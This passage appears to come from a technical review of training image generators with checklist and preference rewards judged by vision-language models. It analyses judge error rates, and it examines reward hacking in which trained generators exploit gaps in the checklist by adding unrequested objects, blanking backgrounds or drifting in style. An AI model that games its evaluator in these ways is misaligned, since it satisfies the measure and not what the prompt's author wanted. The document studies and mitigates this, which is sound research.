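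A direct test of whether splitting the question helps would train two copies of a generator with the same judge model, one on VQAScore's single question and the other on separate questions about the same prompt. People would then rate images from several stages of training, and falling ratings alongside a rising reward would reveal reward hacking. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Kao and colleagues ran this test. Their human studies show that training on a checklist can produce images people prefer, but not that a single question to the same judge would have done worse or been easier to exploit.

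### Prompt-specific criteria and broad marks in November 2026

In November 2026, developers were using both detailed checklists and broader scores. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, describes an image generator for the company's consumer services. The generator's reward for matching the prompt follows RubricRL. A model writes weighted criteria before it receives any image, and a judge then assesses all the images for a prompt together and gives evidence for each decision.

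The team adds three other rewards to the checklist, for aesthetics, lettering and naturalness. The aesthetic reward includes a detector for malformed objects, and the lettering reward penalises any visible text if the prompt gives no reason for it. A misspelt number above a group of turtles would therefore lower the generator's reward, even if it made the judge miscount them.

For image editing, the same team combines checklist scores for following the instruction (r_P), preserving the rest of the image (r_C) and visual quality (r_Q):

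reward = r_P · (0.4 + 0.4·r_C + 0.2·r_Q).

An edit that follows none of the instruction scores zero, however good the image looks. This rule is stricter than RubricRL's average, under which the edit would still earn credit for the other criteria.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) trains its generator on broader criteria. In a single call, a vision-language model scores six aspects of how well the image matches the prompt, including counting, relations and actions, and also scores its technical quality. Counting gets one score, rather than separate answers about the bicycles and the cows. The six prompt-matching aspects contribute 70% of the reward and technical quality the other 30%.

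For each prompt, the team generates 32 images and discards the group unless the scores for matching the prompt differ by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale. This keeps GRPO from turning a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage. During the first stage of training, the reward rose and fewer groups passed this filter. The team concluded that the prompts had become too easy for the generator and added harder ones. But the same pattern could appear if the generator had learned to get high scores from the judge without making better images.

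## Arena-T2I Hard: a checklist with dependencies as a training reward

RubricRL's criteria do not depend on one another, so an image can earn marks for the colour of an object it doesn't contain. In the June 2026 paper that introduced the Arena-T2I Hard benchmark, Ban and colleagues trained generators on a checklist that prevents this by making some questions depend on the answers to others, an idea from Davidsonian Scene Graph. They also trained one generator on the same questions without the dependencies, and on a fixed list of broad questions. These comparisons come closer than the earlier training runs to testing what splitting the prompt into separate questions adds.

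### From a prompt to a graph of questions

Before training, the language model Gemini-3-Pro turns each prompt into yes/no questions. Its instructions are to check one visual attribute per question, cover every important detail, and ask nothing that the prompt does not mention or imply. It also lists each question's parents, much as in Davidsonian Scene Graph.

During training, a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, receives the image, the original prompt and the questions. It answers each question "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and the last two count as zero. The scoring program then works down the graph, starting with the questions that have no parents. If any parent has a zero, the child gets a zero, whatever the model answered. This is the stricter of the two dependency rules compared earlier, and it lowered the score of the picture with white garden chairs instead of bicycles from 0.86 to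 0.43. The reward is the share of questions that end up with a yes.

The dependencies also change how much each requirement weighs. The training prompts average 18.5 questions, and the question with the most children in each prompt has 6.3 children on average. A no to that question, which will often be about the main subject, removes roughly 40% of the possible score. A wrong colour or count with no children removes about 5%, so an image with only that error still scores about 0.95. When a generator can't both draw the subject and get a detail right, the reward strongly favours drawing the subject.

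A stricter rule, such as a veto, would have been hard to train with on these prompts. A person answering the questions for images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium said no 28% of the time, or about five times for an 18-question prompt. A veto would probably have given most images a zero, leaving GRPO little to learn from.

### One or two wrong answers per image

To choose a judge, Ban and colleagues took 100 real user prompts, generated one image for each, and had a human annotator answer all 1,810 questions. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the annotator on 93.0% of them and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. They trained with Qwen3.5-27B because it is easier to run at scale.

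For an 18-question prompt, an error rate of 8.1% means

18 × 0.081 ≈ 1.5

wrong answers per image. If errors were independent, the judge would get all 18 right for only about 22% of images. Each error shifts the score by about 0.06, or by more if it concerns a parent question.

For optimisation, how often a judge wrongly answers yes matters more than its overall error rate. The two stronger judges answered yes to 15% to 19% of the questions whose correct answer was no, about twice their overall error rate. With five such questions per image, that averages just under one false yes per image.

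A third judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was only about five points less accurate overall than the others, but it answered correctly just 49% of the time when the right answer was no. Its overall accuracy was still high because most of the right answers were yes, and it got 99% of those right. Kao and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family when training on their learned rules, but they used its token probabilities instead of its yes/no answers.

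Training generates 24 images for each prompt. If all 24 fail the same requirement, the judge will wrongly pass about four of them, and training will make images like those four more likely. Random errors should largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. Errors with a visible cause, such as clutter that makes objects hard to count, are more dangerous because the generator can learn to produce the cause. The 100-image test doesn't separate random errors from those with a visible cause, and its images came from a generator not trained against the judge.

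### One call or eighteen

The judge can answer all the questions about an image in one call or each question in a separate call. Across the judges tested, the two methods gave the same answer 93.8% of the time, and the resulting image scores correlated at 0.89 or higher. The single call was slightly more accurate for every judge, by at most 1.7 points (for Qwen3.5-27B). Ban and colleagues therefore chose the single call, which is also cheaper.

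When a model answers 18 questions in sequence, an early mistake could influence the later answers. Separate calls would prevent that, but they gave nearly the same answers and were no more accurate, so such influence cannot be causing many of the errors.

It does not show that the errors are independent. Both methods give the same model the same image and prompt. A caption that makes the judge count six turtles instead of eight could do so under both methods, and they would then give the same wrong answer.

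In fact, high agreement suggests that the methods mostly make the same mistakes. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong on 8.1% of questions in one call and on about 9.8% in separate calls. If those errors were unrelated, the methods would agree on only 84% of the questions. When two yes/no answers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if the average agreement of 93.8% holds for this model, the share of questions that both methods get wrong is

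(8.1% + 9.8% − 6.2%) / 2 ≈ 5.9%.

That is about seven in ten of the errors in the single call. Asking separately would leave most of them in place.

The agreement figure doesn't show whether errors on different questions tend to occur in the same image. The 1,810 human answers could help settle this, because one could count how many images have far more errors than chance predicts, but the paper does not report this count. Even with it, 100 images would be too few to find something that fools the whole checklist once in 200 images.

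### Long prompts and two question writers

The Arena-T2I Hard benchmark uses the same kind of checklist to compare finished generators. Its 310 prompts come from Arena, a public website where people enter prompts and vote on the resulting images. Ban and colleagues picked prompts that were unusually long and produced many questions. One portrait prompt, which specifies a tattoo, several piercings and two pupils in each eye, has 74 questions.

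With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, 11 commercial generators scored between 0.523 and 0.855 on Arena-T2I Hard. The same generators scored between 0.894 and 0.970 on DPG-Bench. Their order on Arena-T2I Hard also differs from Arena's ranking by popular vote, so people's general preferences are a poor guide to how well a generator follows long instructions. Recraft V4, for instance, was 29th in the popular vote but fourth of the 11 on Arena-T2I Hard.

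The benchmark depends on the model that writes the questions, so the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.4, write its own set. Every generator scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower on the new questions, but the generators' average scores under the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and none moved by more than one place, which strongly supports the ranking.

Agreement on individual prompts was weaker, with the correlation between the 11 generators' scores on a single prompt averaging 0.67. This figure matters more for optimisation, which compares images for the same prompt. A different question writer would quite often favour a different image. Ban and colleagues did not test whether changing the question writer or the judge during training would produce a different generator.

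### Training on the checklist alone

For training, the researchers drew 10,000 ordinary prompts from the same website and used another 1,000 for testing. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using one reward at a time.

Training only on the checklist raised the generator's checklist score by 8% relative to its starting value, but did not improve its scores from the preference rewards PickScore and HPSv3. Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered the checklist score by about 14%.

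FLUX.1-dev, trained for 1,250 steps, showed a similar conflict. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%, and training on PickScore lowered the checklist score by 1.1%. These runs had no penalty for drifting from the original generator.

The checklist gains on new prompts show that the generators learned something general about satisfying the judge, but not how much of it a person would notice. The fall in PickScore is also hard to interpret. PickScore depends mostly on how attractive an image looks, so the trained generator's images may have become less attractive as they included more of the requested details, a trade some users would welcome. The generator may also have started to draw objects worse while still passing the checklist. Human ratings would help distinguish these explanations, but the human study did not include a generator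 trained only on this checklist.

### Adding PickScore

Ban and colleagues treat the conflict as a reason to use both rewards. Simply adding them is risky, because if PickScore varies by hundredths within a group and the checklist by tenths, the checklist decides almost everything. They therefore normalise each reward separately before adding, a method called GDPO:

advantage = Σ_k w_k · (score_k − group mean_k) / group standard deviation_k.

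Here k indexes the two rewards, and both weights w_k are 1. Each reward then has the same spread within every group, whatever its original scale.

As in ordinary GRPO, this can magnify a judge error. Suppose 23 of the 24 images in a group have the same checklist score, and the judge mistakenly gives the other image one extra yes. That image's checklist advantage is the square root of 23, about 4.8, whether the list has five questions or fifty.

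On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist and PickScore together raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Surprisingly, training on the checklist alone for the same number of steps raised the checklist score by only 6.8%. PickScore may have helped by separating images that tied on the checklist, but the gap could also be partly chance. The paper's repeated tests used new images from the same trained generators, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

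The combination also improved scores when Gemini-3-Flash, which was not used in training, answered the questions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 0.328 to 0.405 on Arena-T2I Hard, compared with 0.353 after training on PickScore alone. On DPG-Bench it went from 0.894 to 0.915, while PickScore alone brought no change. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from quirks in Qwen3.5-27B's answers, though both judges could still miss the same faults in an image.

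### Pairwise tests and 1,899 human votes

In the main evaluation, Gemini-3-Flash compared images from two generators for each of the 1,000 test prompts and chose the better one, following instructions covering faithfulness, lettering and overall quality. It judged every pair in both orders to reduce bias towards the first image. The generator trained on the checklist and PickScore beat every rival, for both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev.

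A vision-language model is not an ideal evaluator here, because it could miss the same faults as the judge used for training. Ban and colleagues therefore also collected 1,899 human votes on images from the Stable Diffusion versions. Voters chose between two images without knowing which generator had produced each one or what Gemini-3-Flash had decided. The table shows how often the voters and Gemini-3-Flash each preferred images from the version trained with the combined reward.

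| Opponent | Human votes | Preferred by humans | Preferred by Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 760 | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| PickScore | 274 | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| Repeated selection | 211 | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| Four preference rewards | 242 | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% | 77.5% |

"Repeated selection" is a version that the researchers fine-tuned on its own best images, as chosen by the checklist and PickScore. "Four preference rewards" is a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward.

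Overall, people chose the combined reward's image in 64.1% of votes. Without the votes against ImageReward, whose images they almost always rejected, the figure is 60.0%. In Gemini-3-Flash's pairwise comparisons, the versions trained on HPSv3, ImageReward and the four-reward sum all lost clearly to the generator they started from, so beating them is not a demanding test.

The comparison with PickScore is the most informative about the checklist, because the checklist is the main thing the combined reward adds. Human preference in that comparison was 56.2% over 274 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 62%, so the advantage is probably real but could be very small. The comparison with the original generator has a narrower interval, 52% to 59%. Both intervals treat the votes as independent and would be wider if several people voted on the same pair.

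People and Gemini-3-Flash agreed on the winner in all six comparisons, but Gemini-3-Flash gave the combined reward a larger margin than people did in five of them, by 14 points in the HPSv3 comparison. This is a reason for caution about smaller differences that only Gemini-3-Flash judged, including all the comparisons between checklists.

### What the dependencies removed

To test the dependencies, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium again with the same questions, judge and PickScore reward, but counted each answer on its own. They also trained three more versions with different lists. The table gives each version's win rate against the full method, as judged by Gemini-3-Flash, where 50% would be a draw.

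| Version | Dependencies | PickScore | Overall | Faithfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions | no | yes | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 15 fixed questions | no | yes | 46.6% | 37.9% |
| Prompt and aesthetic questions | yes | no | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| RubricRL-style list | no | no | 47.0% | 54.8% |

The faithfulness column is rougher than the other because it comes from a program that searched Gemini-3-Flash's written reasons for keywords and couldn't classify 30% to 40% of those reasons. The overall figure for the RubricRL-style list comes from a 1-to-6 score. The paper labels this score aesthetics, but the instructions to Gemini-3-Flash define it as an overall comparison, and it matches the overall verdict for the other three versions.

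Removing the dependencies lowered the overall score by 4.2 points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the whole drop. On faithfulness, where the dependencies should help most, the drop was only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Dependencies prevent only a narrow form of cheating, in which the judge detects that an object is missing but still gives credit for its colour or position, as with the garden chairs. A capable judge seldom contradicts itself this way. Even without dependencies, Qwen3.5-27B could answer "no" or "irrelevant" to a question about the colour of absent bicycles, and both count as zero. Dependencies don't catch scooters that the judge mistakes for bicycles, or a boy and girl who have swapped bicycles.

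Dependencies also make a generator lose much more reward when it leaves out a subject. That alone could train it to draw subjects more reliably, so the improvement may not come from stopping it from earning credit for the attributes of missing objects. Counting how often images from the generator trained without dependencies earned such credit could separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report this count.

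Dependencies also multiply the effect of a false no. In one example with 33 questions, Gemini-3-Flash answered yes when asked separately about a peepal tree, but no when it answered all the questions in one call. That no also cancelled the questions about the tree's green leaves and the sunlight through it. Both had received a yes when asked separately, so the image lost three points instead of one.

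### Fifteen broad questions and a flat list

The fixed list is the closest thing in these experiments to a single question about the whole prompt. Its 15 questions are the same for every image and include "Are the key objects or entities mentioned in the prompt present?" and "Is the image faithful to the prompt overall?". The judge also sees the prompt, so it can work out what each question refers to, but no question names a specific object such as a bicycle or a cow.

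The questions written for each prompt beat this list 53.4% to 46.6% overall and 62.1% to 37.9% on faithfulness. Since the judge model, the PickScore reward and the training settings were the same, this is good evidence that training on specific questions makes a generator follow prompts better than training on broad ones. The difference in the number of questions probably matters little, as the list has 15 and the prompts have 18.5 on average.

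The result does not apply directly to VQAScore, because the fixed list used bare yes/no answers, which tie more often than VQAScore's probabilities do. Some of the advantage of specific questions may therefore come from having fewer ties.

The result for the RubricRL-style list is harder to interpret because the list both removes the dependencies and replaces PickScore with questions about quality, such as whether the lighting is consistent. It lost to the full method overall but won on faithfulness, 54.8% to 45.2%. The longer list of prompt and aesthetic questions, which kept the dependencies but also dropped PickScore, won on faithfulness by a wider margin. Leaving out PickScore may explain both wins, because training then optimises only for satisfying the questions. Ban and colleagues accept that their method is a compromise and does not maximise faithfulness.

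In a direct comparison, the list with dependencies beat the RubricRL-style list 54.0% to 46.0% overall, and the paper presents this as further support for dependencies. But the list with dependencies had about 29 questions per prompt and the RubricRL-style list had 15.5, so the questions themselves could account for the difference.

The main baselines were preference rewards, which measure something different from prompt-following and use other models. No rival generator was trained on one yes/no question to Qwen3.5-27B, with or without PickScore. The experiments therefore show that a specific checklist is a useful addition to a preference reward, but not that it is harder to exploit than VQAScore's question. The voters saw only the version from step 1,000, so they could not have noticed a decline during training. They also chose between two whole images, so their votes could not show which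 faults the questions had missed, such as the unrequested additions that Ban and colleagues penalised with a separate reward in October.

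## Objects nobody asked for: how training exploited the Arena checklist

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues reported training a larger generator, FLUX.2-dev, with the same kind of checklist. One version added an object that the prompt ruled out. Another, trained on the checklist alone, produced images that two model judges rated lower than those from the generator before this training. In response, the researchers added questions about unwanted content and detectors for two other faults.

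### A wooden horse beside the steam

One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. A version of FLUX.2-dev trained on both the checklist and a preference reward also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that this training may encourage a generator to add extra objects because these objects make the required concepts easier to recognise.

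A checklist for this prompt might ask "Are there children's toys?" and "Are there toys formed by steam?". The second question tests

∃x (toy(x) ∧ steam(x)),

which means that at least one toy is made of steam. The word "only" in the prompt adds a stronger requirement,

∀x (toy(x) → steam(x)),

which means that every toy is. The horse makes the second statement false but leaves the first one true. Adding an object can't turn a correct yes to "Is there a toy?" into a no, unless the new object hides the old one. A list of such questions therefore has no way to penalise extra objects. If the steam also contains recognisable toys, every yes is correct and the horse is a literal-satisfaction cheat.

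The horse can even raise the score, because shapes in steam are faint and a judge may miss them. Suppose the judge overlooks the steam toys in 40% of images, and three of the 18 questions can score only if the judge first answers that there are toys. Each miss lowers the score by 4/18, or 0.22, so the average loss is about 0.09. A solid horse gets a yes to the first question, so the other three can also score. The dependencies therefore increase the reward for adding an object that is hard to miss.

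A better question would be "Are all the toys made of steam?". The checklist rules allow it because the prompt states the requirement, but they don't allow questions about things that the prompt neither mentions nor implies. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls such additions object hallucinations and gives the example of a bowl of apples that also contains oranges. Questions about the apples would not catch the oranges, however they were worded.

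### Would one question have noticed the horse?

A single-question judge's question at least includes the word "only". If the question for VQAScore were whether the image shows toys appearing only as shapes in steam, the correct answer for the image with the horse would be no, and an accurate model would give it a low score. This is an inference, since nobody has reported VQAScore's scores for these images. A model could also respond mainly to the presence of toys, steam and a teacup, and then the horse might raise this score too.

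The nearest evidence comes from *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied things that a prompt mentions but that don't belong in the scene. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", for example, one generator put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. The study took pairs of images that the same generator had made for the same prompt, one of which handled the mention correctly, and checked which image scored higher.

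VQAScore favoured the correct image in 95% of pairs when the prompt contained a plain negation, such as "with no book in sight". It favoured the faulty image in 75% of pairs when the prompt was figurative, and in 67% when the prompt was about what someone imagines or remembers. These figures are rough, because even the result for all the prompts together is uncertain by 13 percentage points either way. But they show that putting the whole prompt into one question doesn't guarantee that the model uses all of it.

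Unlike the tiger, the steam toys should appear in the picture, but in a particular form. Huang and colleagues have a category for images that show the thing mentioned in an acceptable form, such as a poster with a tiger looming behind the coach. On figurative prompts, VQAScore gave these images 0.86 on average, compared with 0.74 for faulty ones. The averages cover different prompts and generators, but they suggest that VQAScore might score a good picture of steam toys higher than one with a wooden horse.

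A stronger model may do better with a single overall rating. Claude Opus 5 rated the correct image higher in 88% of the pairs. But Opus 5 had also decided which images were correct, by answering a series of yes/no questions, so this figure may overstate its accuracy. When the unwanted object fitted harmlessly into the scene, as a toy horse on a table might well do, it rated the correct image higher only half the time.

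Training on the checklist may not have caused the horse. In the same work, eight generators that had not been trained on this checklist showed unwanted content in 32% to 62% of images for figurative prompts. Ban and colleagues' single example doesn't establish how much more often the generator added such objects after training, but it does show a fault that the checklist gave the generator no reason to avoid.

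### FLUX.2-dev trained on the checklist alone

The June experiments did not show whether training on the checklist alone made images worse, because voters never saw the results. In October, Ban and colleagues ran a more direct comparison with FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 prompts from Arena, saved five versions during training, and compared each with the original model on 1,000 other prompts.

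The best checklist-trained version won only 36.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini-3.5-flash (95% confidence interval 34.0% to 39.2%) and 36.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Gemini-3.5-flash judged each pair of images in both orders, and a pair counted as half a win if its verdict changed. The win rate was similar, at 33.6%, on 791 prompts from MMRB2 that were not used for training or for choosing the version.

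Ban and colleagues report that this training washed out detail and dropped style and scenery that the prompt had requested. The lost detail is a coverage gap, since a question about whether there is a table doesn't measure how finely the generator draws its wood. The lost style is harder to explain, because the question writer had instructions to cover style. One possible reason is that style often gets only one question out of about 18. If a plainer picture made two objects easier to recognise, the generator would gain more points than it lost.

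Hong and colleagues saw a similar drift towards simple scenes with centred objects when they trained on a prompt-matching score or an object detector. So the problem may come from rewarding only prompt-matching, whether with one question or many. A published recipe that combined older preference rewards with CLIPScore, an object detector and a lettering score did even worse when judged by Gemini, winning 29.0% of comparisons. FLUX.2-dev was already a strong generator, and many kinds of training can make a strong generator worse.

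If the checklist score rose during this run, as it did in the June experiments, the result is reward hacking by the definition used here. The judges' verdicts covered both prompt-following and appearance, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from each.

### Questions about what should be absent

The remedy was a second list of questions. Before training, the language model Gemini-3.1-pro classified each prompt by how open it was to additions, and then wrote questions to match:

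| Type of prompt | Example | Share of prompts | Questions about unwanted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | a pixel-art spaceship with no background | 31% | stated exclusions, background, style, and any prominent additions |
| Neutral | a scene of Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with named landmarks | 44% | only limits that the prompt states |
| Open | "cat in red moccasins" | 24% | none |

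The question about prominent additions is whether the image is free of objects, scenery and decoration that the prompt did not request. It covers the oranges beside the apples without anyone having to predict them. It may not cover the toy horse, because a judge could reason that the prompt did request toys. A more specific question about "only" would be safer.

The answers form a separate reward with the same weight as the checklist and the preference reward. For the preference reward, the researchers used either PickScore or a new model fitted to about 5.6 million votes from Arena. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained version to the untrained one.

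| Training reward | Gemini, Arena model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Unwanted-content questions on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| Unwanted-content questions matched to the prompt | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |

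The checklist was a poor reward by itself, but adding it to a preference reward raised the win rate in all four columns, by 2 to 14 points. Training on preference alone led to generic embellishment and sometimes to missing content, which the checklist discourages. The preference reward presumably preserved the detail and style that the checklist didn't cover.

The new questions helped less consistently. Under Gemini, matching them to the prompt added 5.3 points with the Arena model but only 0.4 with PickScore. Under GPT-5.4, it added 0.4 points with the Arena model and 7.4 with PickScore. (The Gemini gains are listed as 7.1 and 4.9 points in the paper's text, which does not match its tables.) On the 791 outside prompts, the version trained with the Arena model improved from 0.556 to 0.563, a difference small enough to be chance.

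The evidence for the new questions is stronger with Ideogram 4, the second generator trained. With the Arena model as the preference reward, adding the questions raised Gemini's win rate from 0.401 to 0.553, and the other three comparisons showed smaller gains. All the Ideogram runs also included a separate reward for lettering, because training otherwise made the generator worse at writing text.

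### Blank backgrounds

Asking about unwanted content for every prompt led the generator to remove harmless background details along with the unwanted decorations. In one example, the background became a flat white field. With the Arena model, this version won 60.5% of comparisons under the Gemini judge, against 64.2% for the version that applied the questions according to prompt type. With PickScore, asking the questions for every prompt did worse than leaving them out.

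An empty background is a literal-satisfaction cheat of the opposite kind to the toy horse. When asked whether the picture is free of scenery the prompt didn't request, a judge is correct to answer yes, but someone who types "cat in red moccasins" expects the cat to be somewhere. Extra objects can't lower the score on questions about presence, and omissions can't lower it on questions about absence. Using both kinds of question penalises both extremes, but the right amount of background lies between them and depends on what the person who wrote the prompt would have accepted.

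The gate therefore relies on a guess about what the prompt's author intended. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the classifier's label on 77.8%, and on whether the prompt was strict on 89.5%. The classifier labelled 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict as neutral or open, so about one strict prompt in six would not have received the question about prominent additions. Another 20 prompts that they did not consider strict would have received it.

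### Garbled text on a napkin and photographs of storybooks

Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the failures from the best version trained with the gated questions and found two recurring patterns. The generator added unrequested or nonsensical text, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. For example, a prompt for an illustration in the manner of the children's author Elsa Beskow produced something closer to a photograph.

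They then built a detector for each pattern. The text detector checks every image for garbled, misspelt or meaninglessly repeated text. The style detector has a model compare the new image with one by the untrained generator for the same prompt and pick the more photographic of the two. It applies only if the prompt specifies a non-photographic style, since photorealism is not a fault in a picture that should be a photograph.

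The text detector would probably catch "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. A correctly spelt "six turtles" could pass, because the detector checks whether text is garbled, not whether the prompt called for it. *WeLM-Image* penalises any visible text on prompts that don't suit it, which would cover both cases.

Ban and colleagues treat the two faults as exploits of the preference reward rather than of the checklist. This is plausible because people may often vote for photographic images, and a model fitted to their votes could overrate that look even where the prompt rules it out. But the generator had trained on all three rewards, so its failures alone don't show which one was responsible. The other two also failed to prevent the drift, even though the checklist covers style and strict prompts get an extra question about it. Losing two answers may have lowered the reward less than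 the photographic look raised it. Whatever caused the garbled napkin, the checklist didn't cover it.

Ideogram 4 showed no clear signs of either exploit after the same kind of training. Its additional lettering reward may have helped with the text, but the model also showed no photographic drift, which suggests that the generator matters as well as the reward.

### A detector as a reward and as a veto

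The simplest way to use a detector is to add its score to the reward, which raises the reward for clean images and lowers it for faulty ones. Ban and colleagues preferred a one-sided veto. With the veto, a preference contribution of +1.2 becomes zero if a detector finds garbled text, and stays at +1.2 if the image is clean.

| Use of the detectors | Gemini, Arena model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
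|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| Extra reward | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Veto | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |

The extra reward did much worse than the veto in every column, and the gap also appeared on the 791 outside prompts (0.467 against 0.563). The usual explanation is that a rewarded question becomes a new target. For example, an extra reward for avoiding garbled text would encourage leaving text out, even on a shop sign that needs some, because that is the easiest way to avoid garbling it.

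The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers tested the extra reward at only one weight, equal to that of the preference reward and each of the others. Another possible explanation is that this weight diverted too much of the training towards two narrow faults. Counting how often requested lettering disappeared would help to distinguish between these explanations.

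Rewarding a question about faults doesn't always backfire. Hong and colleagues added their artefact question as an ordinary reward and got better images. The gated questions about unwanted content are also ordinary rewards, so all of these questions become targets for training. The white backgrounds are clearer evidence of the danger than the detector comparison, because the cheat is visible in the images. A rewarded question seems safe only if the easiest way to earn a yes is also something the prompt's author would want.

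A veto reduces but doesn't remove the incentive to game a detector. An image with garbled text that the detector misses keeps its full preference reward, so training still favours text that looks convincing enough to get past the detector. The veto also doesn't affect the checklist reward, so a faulty image can still score well on the checklist.

The veto brought no overall improvement over using no detectors. It did 0.7 points worse under Gemini with the Arena model and slightly better under GPT-5.4, and both differences are within the uncertainty. But it seemed to change the kind of images the generator produced. Among wins over the untrained generator, the share that came from clean lettering rose from 3% to 9%, and the share from following the prompt rose from 9% to 16%. Clear losses also rose, from 204 to 234, and only 92 prompts were clear losses both with and without the veto. The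 detectors may have fixed the faults they targeted while training made other images worse.

Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the detectors gave the best results under Gemini, 0.660 with the Arena model and 0.626 with PickScore. Averaging two saved versions from the same run helped less. The combined generator won more than half of the prompts that only the version without detectors had lost, so it kept some of the benefit of each.

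### Ratings from people who wrote the prompts

Human voters on Arena rated three of the trained generators without knowing which one had made each image. The voters had usually written the prompt themselves, so they knew what its author wanted, which no automatic judge does.

Arena summarises the votes in a rating. If two generators' ratings differ by D points, the higher-rated one should win a share

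1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of comparisons between them. The untrained FLUX.2-dev had a rating of 1132.8. The version with gated questions and no detectors reached 1190.3, which implies that it would win about 58% of comparisons with the original. The version with averaged weights reached 1202.1, or about 60%. Gemini's win rates for the same two were 64% and 66%, and GPT-5.4's were 56% and 57%, so the votes fall between the two judges. The trained Ideogram 4 was rated 1223.5, which was 19.5 points above the best open model until then.

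These ratings are good evidence that the full recipe produces images people prefer. They are weak evidence about its parts, because the voters did not rate the versions trained on the checklist alone, with ungated questions, or with detectors as an extra reward. One of the preference rewards also came from millions of earlier votes on the same website, so some of the success on Arena comes from learning what its voters like. With a preference model fitted to only 10,000 votes, Gemini's win rate for the gated recipe was 0.537 instead of 0.642.

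The comparisons between parts depend on Gemini and GPT-5.4 as judges, and Gemini models also wrote the questions and classified the prompts, so a shared misreading of a prompt could affect both the reward and the verdict. The researchers acknowledge that no human checked the checklist questions. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. Differences of 10 points, such as the one between the veto and the extra reward, are likely to hold despite this uncertainty, but the 3.7-point difference between gated and ungated questions may not.

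For each run, the tables also give only the best of five saved versions, chosen by Gemini on the same 1,000 prompts. This makes Gemini's figures slightly too high and hides any decline later in training. The run with the veto and the Arena model probably did decline, because its best two versions came from steps 60 and 90 of 150. Someone who trusted the reward and trained to the end would have got a worse generator than someone who stopped early.
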